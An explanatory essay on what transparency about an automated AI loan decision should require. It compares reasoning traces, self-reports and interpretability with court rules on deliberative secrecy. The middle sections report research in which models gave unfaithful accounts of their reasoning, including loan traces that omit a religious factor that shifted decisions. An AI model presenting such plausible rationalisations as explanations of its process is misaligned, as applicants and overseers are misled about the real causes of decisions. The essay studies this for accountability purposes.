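# What transparency about an AI system's output should require, and whether a model's account of itself counts as explanation

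## What can be disclosed about how an AI system reached an output

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means giving people information about how an AI system works or how it produced a particular output. It matters most when the output decides something for a person, such as whether they get a loan or a university place. Lawyers call a decision automated when it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no human took a meaningful part in it. Data protection law in Europe already entitles that person to some information. People disagree about what the information should include, partly because "how the system reached its decision" can mean several different things.

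Courts have long had to decide how much to disclose about how they reach a judgment. A judge normally publishes reasons and follows a procedure that the parties can see and challenge, while a rule of deliberative secrecy protects the judge's earlier thinking and discussions with colleagues. An AI system also has an outward procedure, and many current systems generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Whether that text should be kept secret or trusted like a judge's deliberation depends on what the text is.

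### The refused loan

A woman applies to her bank for £15,000 to buy a second-hand van. The bank gives her application form, bank statements and credit report, along with its lending policy, to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The policy permits a loan if the applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new loan, stay under 35 per cent of income, forbids it above 45 per cent, and leaves cases in between to judgment. Her payments would come to 38 per cent. On the form, under the purpose of the loan, she mentioned that the van would carry food parcels for her church on Sundays. The model generates several hundred words of reasoning and then a refusal. The bank sends the refusal letter without any employee reading the file, and she writes back to ask why.

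Real banks have automated part of the corporate lending process. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes AI tools that may score and risk-rate a corporate borrower before any banker has made a call, and others that help draft the credit memorandum. Unlike at the invented bank, people still sit on the credit committee at the end of that process.

### Five possible replies

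The bank could send her a record of the decision process, meaning the outward steps of the decision: which model produced the refusal, which documents went in, what policy and instructions applied, what checks ran, and that no employee took part. An auditor can check such a record against logs and contracts without knowing how the model works inside. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, recommends much of this. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* includes a "responsibility explanation" (who runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review) and a "data explanation" (what data went into a particular decision, and how). The ICO also separates process from outcome, but it classes the inputs to a particular decision as outcome, while this report classes them as part of the decision process.

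The bank can also give the applicant its stated reasons for refusing her. It might say that debt payments would take 38 per cent of her income and leave too little for a bad month. The ICO calls this a rationale explanation and sees two main uses for it. The applicant can object if the reasoning looks flawed, or work out what to change before she applies again if it looks sound. A bank employee may write these reasons, or the bank may paste in text that the model produced with its decision, and she would have no way to tell which.

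The reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that the model generated before its answer. In the loan case, it contains the applicant's income, the calculation of the ratio and a discussion of what the policy leaves to judgment. The trace is the closest thing in the case to a judge's private deliberation. The bank may not have a full copy, because the company that provides the model can show the trace, summarise it or hide it.

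Producing an explanation after the fact takes almost no effort. An employee opens the file and types in the applicant's question, and the model generates an answer. That answer is a self-report, which is a statement by a model about why or how it produced an output. Anything in the trace about the grounds for the refusal is also a self-report.

The bank could also commission measurements of the model's internal computation. A language model is a very large network of numerical operations, and researchers can read the numbers while it runs, change some of them and see what happens to the output. This is the only item in the bank's possible reply that involves looking at the computation itself.

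### Text before the answer and text after it

The trace and the later explanation can look identical, but they differ because of how a language model produces text. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out this loop formally. Because each token is drawn at random, the same application can lead to different text on two runs.

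*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. She has to write down anything she will need later. The model's tokens serve as its whiteboard, and what is written there shapes the next step.

The point has a simple mathematical form, which *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, uses. Write x for the application, t for the trace and y for the decision. Then

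p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model generates the trace t from the application x, then generates the decision y from both. A different trace can therefore make a different decision more likely. If the trace had focused on the applicant's four years of steady wages, the model might have approved the loan. If an employee requests an explanation e the next day, the model generates it from p(e | x, t, y). The decision is already among the inputs, so nothing in e can change it. Likewise, when a single reply contains both a decision and reasons, the reasons can affect the decision, as a trace does, only if the model generates them first.

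A less common kind of model is an exception. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, so later words can influence earlier ones. Reasons that appear below the verdict in the same block might therefore have helped shape it, though an explanation requested the next day could not have.

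Even if a trace can influence a model's answer, it may not have done so in a particular case. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple statistical readout, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before the trace began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour. It scored between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped most. They also replaced the trace with a row of dots, and in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in at most a fifth of cases.

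Yet when the researchers substituted a misleading trace on the anachronism questions, every model switched its answer more than half the time, so a trace can steer a model even when the model does not need it. These models are far smaller than what a bank would now buy, and the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the loan. Still, a judgment call about a 38 per cent ratio seems likely to have more in common with the social questions than with the deductions.

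Another weakness of the later explanation is that, depending on the product, the model may generate it without access to the trace. According to OpenAI's documentation, its models from before GPT-5.6 do not by default receive their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while the GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, describes a similar change between older and newer models. Without the trace, a model has only the application and the refusal to work from, much like an outsider given the file. The same is true of a newer model if the employee pastes the papers into a new conversation.

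### What measurement adds, and what it costs

Seeing the trace would not settle how the system reached its output either, because a trace is not a log of the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute 42 from the earlier numbers, and needs them to do so, but a reader who sees only the sequence cannot be sure what rule produced it. The program could even add ten to every number it stores and subtract ten when reading it back. It would work just as well, but the reader would mistake the stored numbers for the ones used in the calculation.

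Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its reasoning didn't match its computation. The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, with one path estimating the total and another determining the last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Researchers discovered the mismatch only by measuring the model's internal computation.

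In another experiment, the same team asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They saw internal features for Texas become active before the answer "Austin" appeared. When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports their account of the intermediate step, because the swap should have failed if that account were wrong.

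The bank could not easily do this for the applicant. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. A loan file contains thousands of words. The method is also limited in principle, because researchers draw the map of features by training a more readable substitute for the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the map therefore describes the substitute first. Intervening on the original model reduces this concern but does not remove it.

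A newer technique is meant to avoid that work by translating internal states directly into English. One adapted copy of the model describes a state, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards a close match. Šekrst and Geld object that a close match shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state. The description may still be wrong about what the state does. Their objection seems sound as far as the training criterion goes. If they are right, a bank that sent the applicant such a description would be giving her more generated text that needs a separate check.

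### Faithful, plausible, and justified

The schoolbook account of 36 plus 59 is convincing, but it misdescribes what the model did. The usual source for this distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which adopted existing terms and argued that researchers kept confusing them. Plausibility is how convincing an account is to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately the account reflects the process that produced the output or, in more practical terms, how well it identifies the factors that caused the output.

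Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of the prediction, and believes the account reflects how the program worked. A plausible but unfaithful account may then be the worst case, since an implausible one would have made the judge suspicious. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an account, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the account. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any account simplifies and a perfectly faithful one will probably never exist.

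Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and compared the decisions. This is a counterfactual test, in which one factor is changed and the system is run again to see whether the output changes as the account implies. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the trace for the rejected version, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the trace for the approved version.

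An average shift of that size does not change most individual decisions, and one pair in which the decision flipped is weak evidence because every run involves chance. Still, a loan officer who read either trace would have found nothing odd in it.

The letter to the invented applicant may therefore be entirely correct. Her ratio is 38 per cent, and the policy does allow a refusal. The letter justifies the decision but may not explain it, however good the bank's grounds are. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for an AI system's statements. A "rationalising" explanation shows why a statement is rational to believe, while a "process" explanation describes how the system arrived at it, for instance by finding the claim on Wikipedia. Similarly, a bank can justify a decision by showing that the rules and the facts support it, without explaining what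 brought it about.

People often use "explaining" an output to mean both justifying it and describing how the system reached it, and official guidance can mix the two as well. The ICO describes the primary aim of explaining an AI decision as "justifying a particular result to the individual", and then asks organisations to show how the system behaved to reach that result. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats justification and persuasion as one purpose of human explanations among several, including checking someone's understanding and assigning blame. A text that justifies a result well can still be useless for these other purposes.

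A justification lets the applicant argue that the policy is unfair or that the bank got her income wrong. But if she mistakes it for an explanation, she may spend a year paying down her debts and be refused again because the sentence about the church is still on the form. A faithful explanation would not have justified the refusal, but it would have told her that the sentence contributed to it.

Her letter to the bank leaves open what the bank should owe her. This could be the record of the decision process, the stated reasons, the reasoning trace, an explanation generated on request, measurements of the model's computation, or some combination of these. The letter also leaves open whether the model's own statements can serve as any of these, and if so, whether they would serve as a justification of the refusal or as evidence of its cause.

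## What tribunals must disclose and what they may keep secret

The van buyer might have had a legal right to reasons if a public official had refused her a permit, rather than a bank refusing her a loan. Canada's leading case on that right is *Baker v. Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen who had lived in Canada for years without permission, applied to stay on compassionate grounds. An immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for them, the department sent a junior officer's notes on the file.

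The Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, particularly when the decision matters greatly to the person affected. It accepted the notes as the reasons, then set the refusal aside, partly because the remarks in them about Baker's children and her psychiatric illness would have led a reasonable reader to suspect bias.

The judgment also explains what reasons are for. Officials who must write them tend to think a case through more carefully. The person affected can see whether anyone considered her arguments, and may accept a loss more readily if someone did. She also needs reasons to appeal, because a reviewing court can't easily correct an error in reasoning that nobody wrote down.

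How much fairness a public body owes varies from case to case. The Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice (CIAJ, 2017) lists the five factors from *Baker* that affect it: the nature of the decision and the process behind it, the governing statute, the decision's importance to the person affected, her legitimate expectations, and the body's own choice of procedure. *Baker* concerns public decision-makers, so the invented bank would owe its applicant nothing under it.

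### Questions about procedure and questions about thinking

Under the rule of deliberative secrecy, nobody can ordinarily make judges or tribunal members testify about their drafts, discussions or changes of mind.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Social Affairs Commission v. Noémie Tremblay* (*Tremblay*) set the main limit on that rule in April 1992. A woman on welfare had claimed the cost of medical dressings. The two tribunal members who heard her appeal drafted a decision in her favour, but the tribunal routinely sent drafts to its legal counsel and discussed disputed ones at a meeting of all the members. She lost after such a meeting and wanted evidence about how the practice worked. The court allowed questions about the practice because they concerned the tribunal's formal procedure rather than the members' thinking about her case. It then found that the procedure had compromised the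 members' appearance of independence.

In *Cherubini Metal Works Ltd. v. Nova Scotia (Attorney General)* (2007), the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal applied the distinction to specific questions. A metal company claimed that the province and two unions had harassed it out of business. It wanted to question two former members of a board that had refused certificates to its crane operators. The court held that secrecy did not cover the members' background and experience. Secrecy did cover what information the board typically received, since that concerned procedure, but a court could lift it for a valid reason. The core of the secrecy covered what the board had received about this company, what else it had considered, and how it had treated comparable employers. The company lost because it had no valid reason for lifting the secrecy.

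The parties know what they filed, but a Canadian tribunal member may refuse to testify about what the tribunal received or relied on, so some of the inputs to a decision may stay secret.

Tribunals with many members have good reason to discuss draft decisions, because panels with similar cases ought to reach similar results. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted such discussions in *Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990), provided that nobody compelled the panel to decide against its own opinion. Its decision in *Ellis-Don Ltd. v. Labour Relations Board (Ont.) et al* (2001) set out the conditions. The panel must ask for the discussion, and superiors cannot impose it. Colleagues who did not hear the evidence may discuss law and policy but may not reassess the facts. The panel must remain free to ignore those colleagues' views.

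In *Ellis-Don*, a labour board panel drafted a decision that a union had abandoned its bargaining rights, which would have helped the building contractor on the other side. After a meeting of the full board, the panel reversed itself and the contractor lost. The contractor suspected tampering. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the final decision by seven votes to two. A changed draft does not by itself show impropriety, and without other evidence a court presumes that a tribunal followed its procedure correctly. *Tremblay* also involved a changed draft, but there the court had evidence of how the consultation worked.

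### A school board that wanted the same protection

In June 2009 the executive committee of a Quebec school board met to decide whether a teacher's criminal record was relevant to his job. It heard him, deliberated in private, and then voted in public to dismiss him. The collective agreement allowed dismissal only after "thorough deliberations", so his union called three committee members to testify about what was said in private. The board claimed deliberative secrecy.

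The union won in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Commission scolaire de Laval v. Syndicat de l’enseignement* (2016). All seven judges would have let the arbitrator hear the witnesses, although three disagreed with the rest about how closely a court should review his ruling. The majority held that secrecy protects bodies that adjudicate, such as courts and tribunals. The committee had acted as an employer ending a contract, and neither being a public body nor applying a statute made it a tribunal. The judges also noted that, under the board's argument, the committee could have chosen whether its members would ever have to testify, because it could choose whether to meet in private. A judge can't lift the secrecy, even when it would be convenient to explain a judgment.

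The board also relied on the rule that courts do not inquire into a legislature's motives for passing a law. It argued that a committee acting by written resolution likewise has no motives apart from those stated in the resolution. The Supreme Court of Canada confined the rule to legislative, regulatory, policy and purely discretionary decisions by public bodies. It warned that otherwise private corporations that act by resolution could keep their directors from testifying even where the testimony would be highly relevant. On this reasoning, a bank's credit committee would have no deliberative secrecy either, even if its meetings closely resembled a court's.

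The judges in *Laval* also said that questions about procedure are quite hard to tell apart from questions about the grounds for a decision. The teacher had applied for a pardon, and if a lawyer asked the committee members whether they considered that application, the question could be about both the procedure they followed and their grounds for dismissing him. The judges did not have to separate the two because the committee had no secrecy to protect, but a court dealing with a real tribunal would have to.

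### Private arbitration

Parties to a contract can agree to send their disputes to arbitrators, who act as private judges. In *CZT v CZU* (2023), a case in the Singapore International Commercial Court, a supplier had lost an arbitration about defective goods by two votes to one. The third arbitrator, whom the supplier had nominated, refused to sign the award and sent the parties a long dissent. He accused his colleagues of serious procedural misconduct, bias, and trying to conceal the true reasons for their decision. The supplier asked the court to set aside the award and to order all three arbitrators to produce their records of deliberations.

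The supplier had originally asked for every note, draft and piece of correspondence on the main liability question. At the hearing it dropped that request, which the court considered too broad and speculative, and asked only for documents that the dissent had mentioned. One was a draft award from May 2021. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administered the arbitration, had approved the draft, but the majority then revised it. The supplier believed that the draft contained the real grounds for the decision.

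Its lawyers argued that a draft award is not a discussion between arbitrators and so is not part of their deliberations. The court found this unrealistic. The ICC's reviewers can comment on the substance of a draft, and the arbitrators can still alter it, so they are still deliberating until they have signed the final award and sent it to the parties.

The Singapore International Commercial Court ruled that what it called the "essential process" of an arbitration was never secret, whereas in Nova Scotia a tribunal's procedure is secret until someone gives a valid reason to lift the secrecy. In Singapore, if two arbitrators shut the third out of their discussions, a party can ask about it without meeting any special test, and can get the relevant records with the passages on reasoning blacked out. The court relied partly on *Duke of Buccleuch* (1872), where the House of Lords allowed questions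 about what matters the parties had put before an arbitrator, but not about how he had reached his decision. So a lawyer could ask an arbitrator in Singapore a question about inputs that a tribunal member in Nova Scotia could probably refuse to answer.

The Singapore test is much harder to meet when a party seeks the reasoning itself. A court will order arbitrators to produce it only in the "very rarest of cases", when the interests of justice outweigh the case for secrecy. The allegations must be very serious and have real prospects of success. The court gave corruption as an example. It thought bias might also qualify, but left the question open because the supplier had too little evidence of bias.

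Yean and Ho, in *The Confidentiality of Arbitral Deliberations*, call the test defensible and recommend it to other courts. Plotkin, a Canadian lawyer, finds it somewhat different from Canadian law on administrative tribunals, where a party needs valid reasons to believe that the tribunal broke the rules of natural justice. An Ontario judge suggested in *Noble China* (1998) that arbitrators might deserve stronger secrecy than administrative tribunals because the parties choose them. Plotkin answers that parties do not always choose their arbitrators, and that choosing an arbitrator hardly permits that arbitrator to act unfairly. The second answer is better because it would hold even if every party chose its own arbitrator.

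### The American rule

In the United States, the rule against probing a decision-maker's mind also covers officials who run government departments. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he set maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The US Supreme Court said he should not have had to answer, any more than a judge would. Some of those questions look procedural by Canadian standards, so the American rule seems to protect more of what happens before a decision.

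*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) states the exception. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without making formal findings. The court said that if officials made findings at the time, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour to question them about their thinking. Without such findings, however, questioning the officials might be the only way for a court to review the decision. The court also refused to accept the government's affidavits, which were after-the-fact justifications written for the lawsuit, as a substitute for the record that the Secretary had before him.

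American judges have also occasionally heard from arbitrators. *CZT* discusses a 1990 New York case in which a dissenting arbitrator accused the majority of bias and of excluding him from deliberations. The judge took evidence from the arbitrators, concluded that the dissenter was simply frustrated at failing to persuade his colleagues, and warned against treating the hearing as a precedent. In a 2011 Nebraska case about whether one side had dropped a defence during the arbitration, the court ordered the arbitrator to produce documents, including records of deliberations, for a magistrate judge to read in private first. The Singapore International Commercial Court thought this consistent with its own approach, because whether someone dropped a defence is a fact about the proceedings, not about the arbitrator's thinking.

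### Why courts keep deliberations secret

The main justification for keeping judges' deliberations secret is judicial independence. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *MacKeigan v. Hickman* (1989) that neither the government nor the legislature can make a judge explain how and why she reached a decision, since a judge who had to account to them could not be independent of them. Administrative tribunals, which are usually part of the executive, get weaker protection, and the Court said in *Laval* that their secrecy is not absolute.

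Courts also want the members of a panel to speak frankly to one another. In *CZT* the judges accepted that arbitrators would otherwise exchange only cautious, selected views. An arbitrator should be able to change his mind without having to explain himself to the party that appointed him. A similar concern in *Ellis-Don* was that tribunal members would stop consulting colleagues if someone could later question them about it, and that tribunals would lose an important way of keeping their decisions consistent. These predictions about how people behave are plausible, but the Singapore court in *CZT* supported its prediction with legal commentary and earlier judgments, not with any study of arbitrators.

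It may be easier to believe that disclosure would affect an individual's notes. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Canada (Privacy Commissioner) v. Canada (Labour Relations Board)* (1996), a bus driver who had lost a complaint against his union asked for the notes that the board's members had made at his hearing. The notes summarised the proceedings, with occasional comments. The judge refused to order disclosure. He thought that people who decide cases need to record their impressions during a hearing, including of a witness's credibility, without worrying about who might read them later. He also found nothing that authorised intruding into their thinking beyond what their published reasons revealed.

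Officials' notes helped Mavis Baker three years later. The two outcomes are compatible because the immigration officer was an administrator, not a member of an adjudicative tribunal, and the notes were the only reasons Baker was given for the decision.

Another justification for keeping deliberations secret is finality. If losing parties could see the deliberations, many would find some difference between an early view and the final decision and use it to challenge the decision. Secrecy also limits the burden of giving evidence. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal worried that decision-makers might otherwise spend more time testifying about their decisions than making them.

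Because these reasons concern the system as a whole, an individual member cannot waive the secrecy. *Deliberative secrecy for tribunals reinforced* (LeBlanc, 2023) describes an Ontario case, *Grogan*, in which a former panel member was willing to talk about a disciplinary hearing. The court said the privilege was not hers to waive.

### Proving a fault that the secrecy may hide

The best evidence that a tribunal took orders from outside, or made up its mind in advance, is often in its deliberations. To see them, a party must first produce other evidence of the fault. *Payne v. Ontario Human Rights Commission* (2000) sets the Canadian threshold, which the Ontario Divisional Court quotes in *Bokhari v. Top Medical Transportation Services* (2025). The party must go beyond conjecture and show a "clearly articulated and objectively reasonable concern" that someone may have infringed a legal right.

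Payne met that threshold with an affidavit from a commissioner who was in office when the commission considered her complaint. According to LeBlanc, the court allowed a staff member who had attended the deliberations to be questioned about what materials he or she had given the decision-makers.

Few people have a witness like that, and even an insider's evidence may not be enough. In *Grogan*, a teacher had lost her certificate after making groundless accusations against a colleague. She produced an affidavit from a former panel member, who suspected that regulatory staff had influenced the decision and that an employee had drafted it. The court called the affidavit vague and speculative. The witness had resigned before the deliberations and had not seen the drafting. The teacher pointed out that the witness's notes could therefore reveal little about the final decision, but the court replied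 that producing them would probably lead to further questions for the other members. LeBlanc, whose firm advises the committee that heard the disciplinary case, acknowledges that the requirement for specific evidence is hard to meet in most circumstances.

*Bokhari* presents the courts' side more favourably. A man claimed that his employer had dismissed him for requesting two weeks off with an ankle injury. A human rights tribunal ruled that the injury was not a disability and rejected his claim. He suspected that a secret internal protocol had forced the adjudicator to apply a stricter standard of proof, and he summoned two former senior members and the registrar to testify. The tribunal had published a practice direction that left adjudicators free to choose the standard, and its published decisions showed that they chose different ones. A freedom of information search found no secret protocol,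 and the adjudicator had explained in writing which standard she used. The Ontario Divisional Court quashed the summonses because they were based on speculation.

The usual reply to the objection is that a party can often prove her case from the record. The record will normally show whether a tribunal ignored an argument, refused to hear a witness or relied on something that neither side had raised. In *CZT*, the supplier accepted that the arbitration record was enough to decide whether the majority had relied on points that nobody had argued. The court refused to open the deliberations just so the supplier could investigate the dissenter's other accusations.

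The supplier said that the dissenter was in an impossible position, since he could not support his accusations without revealing the deliberations. The court pointed out that he had already revealed much about them, yet had never said what the untruthful statements were or how the reasons in the final award differed from those in the May draft. That is a persuasive answer to this dissenter, but it doesn't help a party whose arbitrators all agree, because nobody on the panel will tell her what to look for. If the fault left no trace in the record, she may never learn of it, and in Canada she will also face the presumption that the tribunal acted properly.

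Some judges have found this hard to accept. Administrative Law Matters' *Opening Closed Doors*, a commentary on the *Laval* litigation, describes a 2013 case about the Canadian Judicial Council, which investigates complaints against judges. Justice Stratas dissented because he thought a successful claim of immunity from disclosure would stop the reviewing court from doing its job. The commentary also quotes a British judge, Lord Toulson, who asked in 2014 how an uninformed public could trust bodies to conduct quasi-judicial inquiries properly.

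The supplier's most troubling accusation was that the majority had decided the case on grounds that did not appear in the award. The Singapore International Commercial Court doubted that even this was serious enough to justify disclosing the deliberations. The majority had chosen which reasons to give for its findings, and those reasons would "stand or fall on their own merits". The court did not think that a suspicion of insincerity was normally a ground for looking behind them, though whether a decision-maker's reasons must be sincere is a separate question.

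That position is much easier to defend when the reasons are full enough to test. In *Bokhari*, the Ontario Divisional Court distinguished *Payne* partly because the adjudicator had already given the man with the ankle injury substantial reasons, including on the standard of proof. In *Overton Park*, by contrast, the officials might have had to testify because there were no findings.

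## The case for requiring the process and the reasons, not the deliberation

The courts in *Bokhari* and *Overton Park* were less willing to look behind a decision when the decision-maker had already given full reasons or findings. Similarly, under one proposal for AI, the law would require a complete record of the decision process and proper stated reasons, but not disclosure of the model's internal deliberation.

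The argument starts from what the van buyer could do with the information, such as correct a mistake, challenge the lending policy or apply again with a better chance. For any of these she needs to know what the bank considered, which rule it applied, and what would have changed the result. The reasoning trace may contain all of that, but scattered through several hundred words of arithmetic, repetition and abandoned ideas. If she found a sentence leaning towards approval, she would probably seize on it, as the supplier in *CZT* seized on the draft award from May 2021. But a model that sets out both sides of a borderline case will often generate such a sentence before refusing.

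The process record and the reasons are also easier to check than the trace. The applicant can work out the 38 per cent from her bank statements, and an auditor can compare the list of documents with the system's logs. Nothing in her file would show whether a particular sentence in the trace affected the refusal. Stated reasons also commit the bank in a way that a trace does not. If the bank tells her that 38 per cent leaves too little for a bad month, it will have to justify lending to her neighbour at 39 per cent.

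This argument does not assume that a model deserves a judge's privacy. Secrecy protects judges' independence and candour. Someone could think both are irrelevant to software and still doubt that the bank should have to send the trace. The bank could keep it for an auditor.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, take a similar view in *Accountable Algorithms*. They argue that publishing a system's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its operator to account. They propose that the operator fix its rule in advance with a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the rule secret and prevents the operator from changing it later. The operator can then prove mathematically, without making the rule public, that it applied the rule to a given case. For the loan, the bank would have to commit to the model version, its instructions and the random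 numbers used to draw each token. The proof would show that the bank used the same procedure for her application as for everyone else's, though the procedure could still be a bad one.

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues want explanations to answer questions such as which factors mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. They don't think this requires tracing every signal through the system, just as explaining a human decision doesn't require tracing signals through neurons. But whether changing a factor would have changed the decision depends on how the system actually behaves, so a good justification would not be enough for them. The European Union's highest court took a broadly similar position on automated credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

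### What the bank would send

French administrative law has a ready-made checklist. *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, an official commentary by France's Conseil constitutionnel, quotes the relevant article. When an authority bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, that person can ask how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, what data it processed and where the data came from, what parameters and weights the authority applied to her case, and what operations the algorithm carried out. The invented bank is not a French authority, but it could adapt the list and write something like this:

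> A language model refused your application on 4 March. We enclose its name, version and provider. No employee read your file. The model received your application form, including your answer about the purpose of the loan, your bank statements, your credit report, our lending policy and our instructions to the model. We enclose the policy and the instructions. Our policy permits a loan if your monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would be under 35 per cent of your income, and forbids it if they would be above 45 per cent. Between those limits, the decision is a matter of judgment. Your payments would be £950 out of a monthly income of £2,500, which is 38 per cent. We refused because payments at that level would leave you too little for a bad month. If you had asked for £11,000 on the same terms, your payments would have been just under 35 per cent and the policy would have permitted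 the loan. Our software checked the calculation. We ran your application through the model only once. You can send us corrections and ask an employee to decide the application again.

With this letter, she could spot a wrong income figure, ask for a smaller loan or take the policy to an ombudsman. She would also learn that the model received her answer about the purpose of the loan, including the sentence about the church.

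She would not learn whether that sentence mattered. The £11,000 figure comes from the policy, not the model, and between 35 and 45 per cent the policy doesn't determine the answer. To find out what would have changed the result for a £15,000 loan, the bank would have to run counterfactual tests and repeat each one to allow for chance. Supporters of this view can demand these tests without contradicting themselves, since the tests require only the model's decisions, not its trace. Without them, borderline applicants get a poor answer from the letter about what would have changed their result.

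### Parcoursup and the universities' spreadsheets

Parcoursup is the national platform through which French school leavers apply to higher education. It replaced a system that ranked applicants for oversubscribed non-selective courses by region, order of preference and family situation, and broke ties by lottery. In 2017 the French data protection authority objected that this ranking was entirely automated. It also found that people who challenged the result got a standard reply with no information about how the algorithm worked.

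From 2018 the institutions did the ranking. Under Parcoursup, a commission for each oversubscribed non-selective course examines the applications and makes proposals to the head of the institution, who decides. The government published the national platform's algorithm that May, but it mainly turns the institutions' rankings into offers, so an applicant can't learn from it why a university ranked her 600th. The reason might be in a spreadsheet, since commissions commonly used one with a row for each applicant and a column for each criterion. In 2019 half of all courses used a version that the ministry supplied, and set the weights themselves.

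The usual French rules would have entitled applicants to the details of these "local algorithms" and required institutions to publish the main ones online. Parliament made an exception to protect the secrecy of the teaching teams' deliberations. Only rejected applicants could then ask for information, and only for the criteria and methods used to assess their own applications and the educational reasons for the decision. A students' union, UNEF, asked several universities for their algorithms and source code. A court in Guadeloupe ordered one university to comply, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed that order in June 2019.

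UNEF then challenged the exception itself under the Declaration of Human and Civic Rights of 1789, which entitles society to hold public officials to account. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* largely upheld the exception. The judges noted Parliament's view that, where an algorithm is involved, setting the criteria can't be separated from assessing each application. They accepted that secrecy served the independence of the teaching teams. They also relied on the law's requirement that people assess every application, and on rejected applicants' ability to learn how the institution had weighted its criteria.

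But the Conseil thought it disproportionate for outsiders to learn nothing even after admissions had finished. It therefore read into the law a requirement that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and how far it used algorithms to apply them.

This section's position would draw roughly that line, although the public gets less than the van buyer would get from the letter above. The Conseil did not require institutions to publish their weights, spreadsheets or code. A rejected applicant can get the weights, but only after she has chosen her courses.

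The presence of human assessors mattered because the Conseil had ruled in 2018 that a public authority can't base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. A French public body that decided cases as the invented bank does would therefore have to give up either secrecy or full automation.

### Rules that nobody announced

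In an interview reported in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020), UNEF's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, called the secrecy of the universities' deliberations a decoy. He argued that defining an algorithm is not part of deliberating and that disclosing it would reveal nothing the commission had discussed. If he is right, this secrecy could let an institution hide any rule by adopting it in a private meeting.

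France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found evidence for this worry. Commissions' settings did not always match the expectations they had published. According to AEF info's *Parcoursup* (2020), the auditors also found that some commissions had considered which school an applicant came from, which the ministry's tool did not provide for. They doubted that the commissions were much like examination juries, since the head of the institution made the final decision, and recommended repealing the exception. In *Laval*, the Supreme Court of Canada had similarly rejected a school board's claim to a tribunal's secrecy for a decision it had made as an employer.

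The best answer to Mathonnet's objection is to define deliberation narrowly. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, argued in 2019 that publishing the criteria and the exact method of applying them would not breach the secrecy of deliberation, because it would not reveal what anyone thought of a particular application. By this definition, a weight that a commission applies to every applicant is a rule, even if the commission chose it while deliberating. Parliament's contrary view has some merit, since a commission might adjust its weights after seeing whom they favour, and a record of those adjustments could reveal opinions about individuals. But publishing only the final weights would not reveal those opinions.

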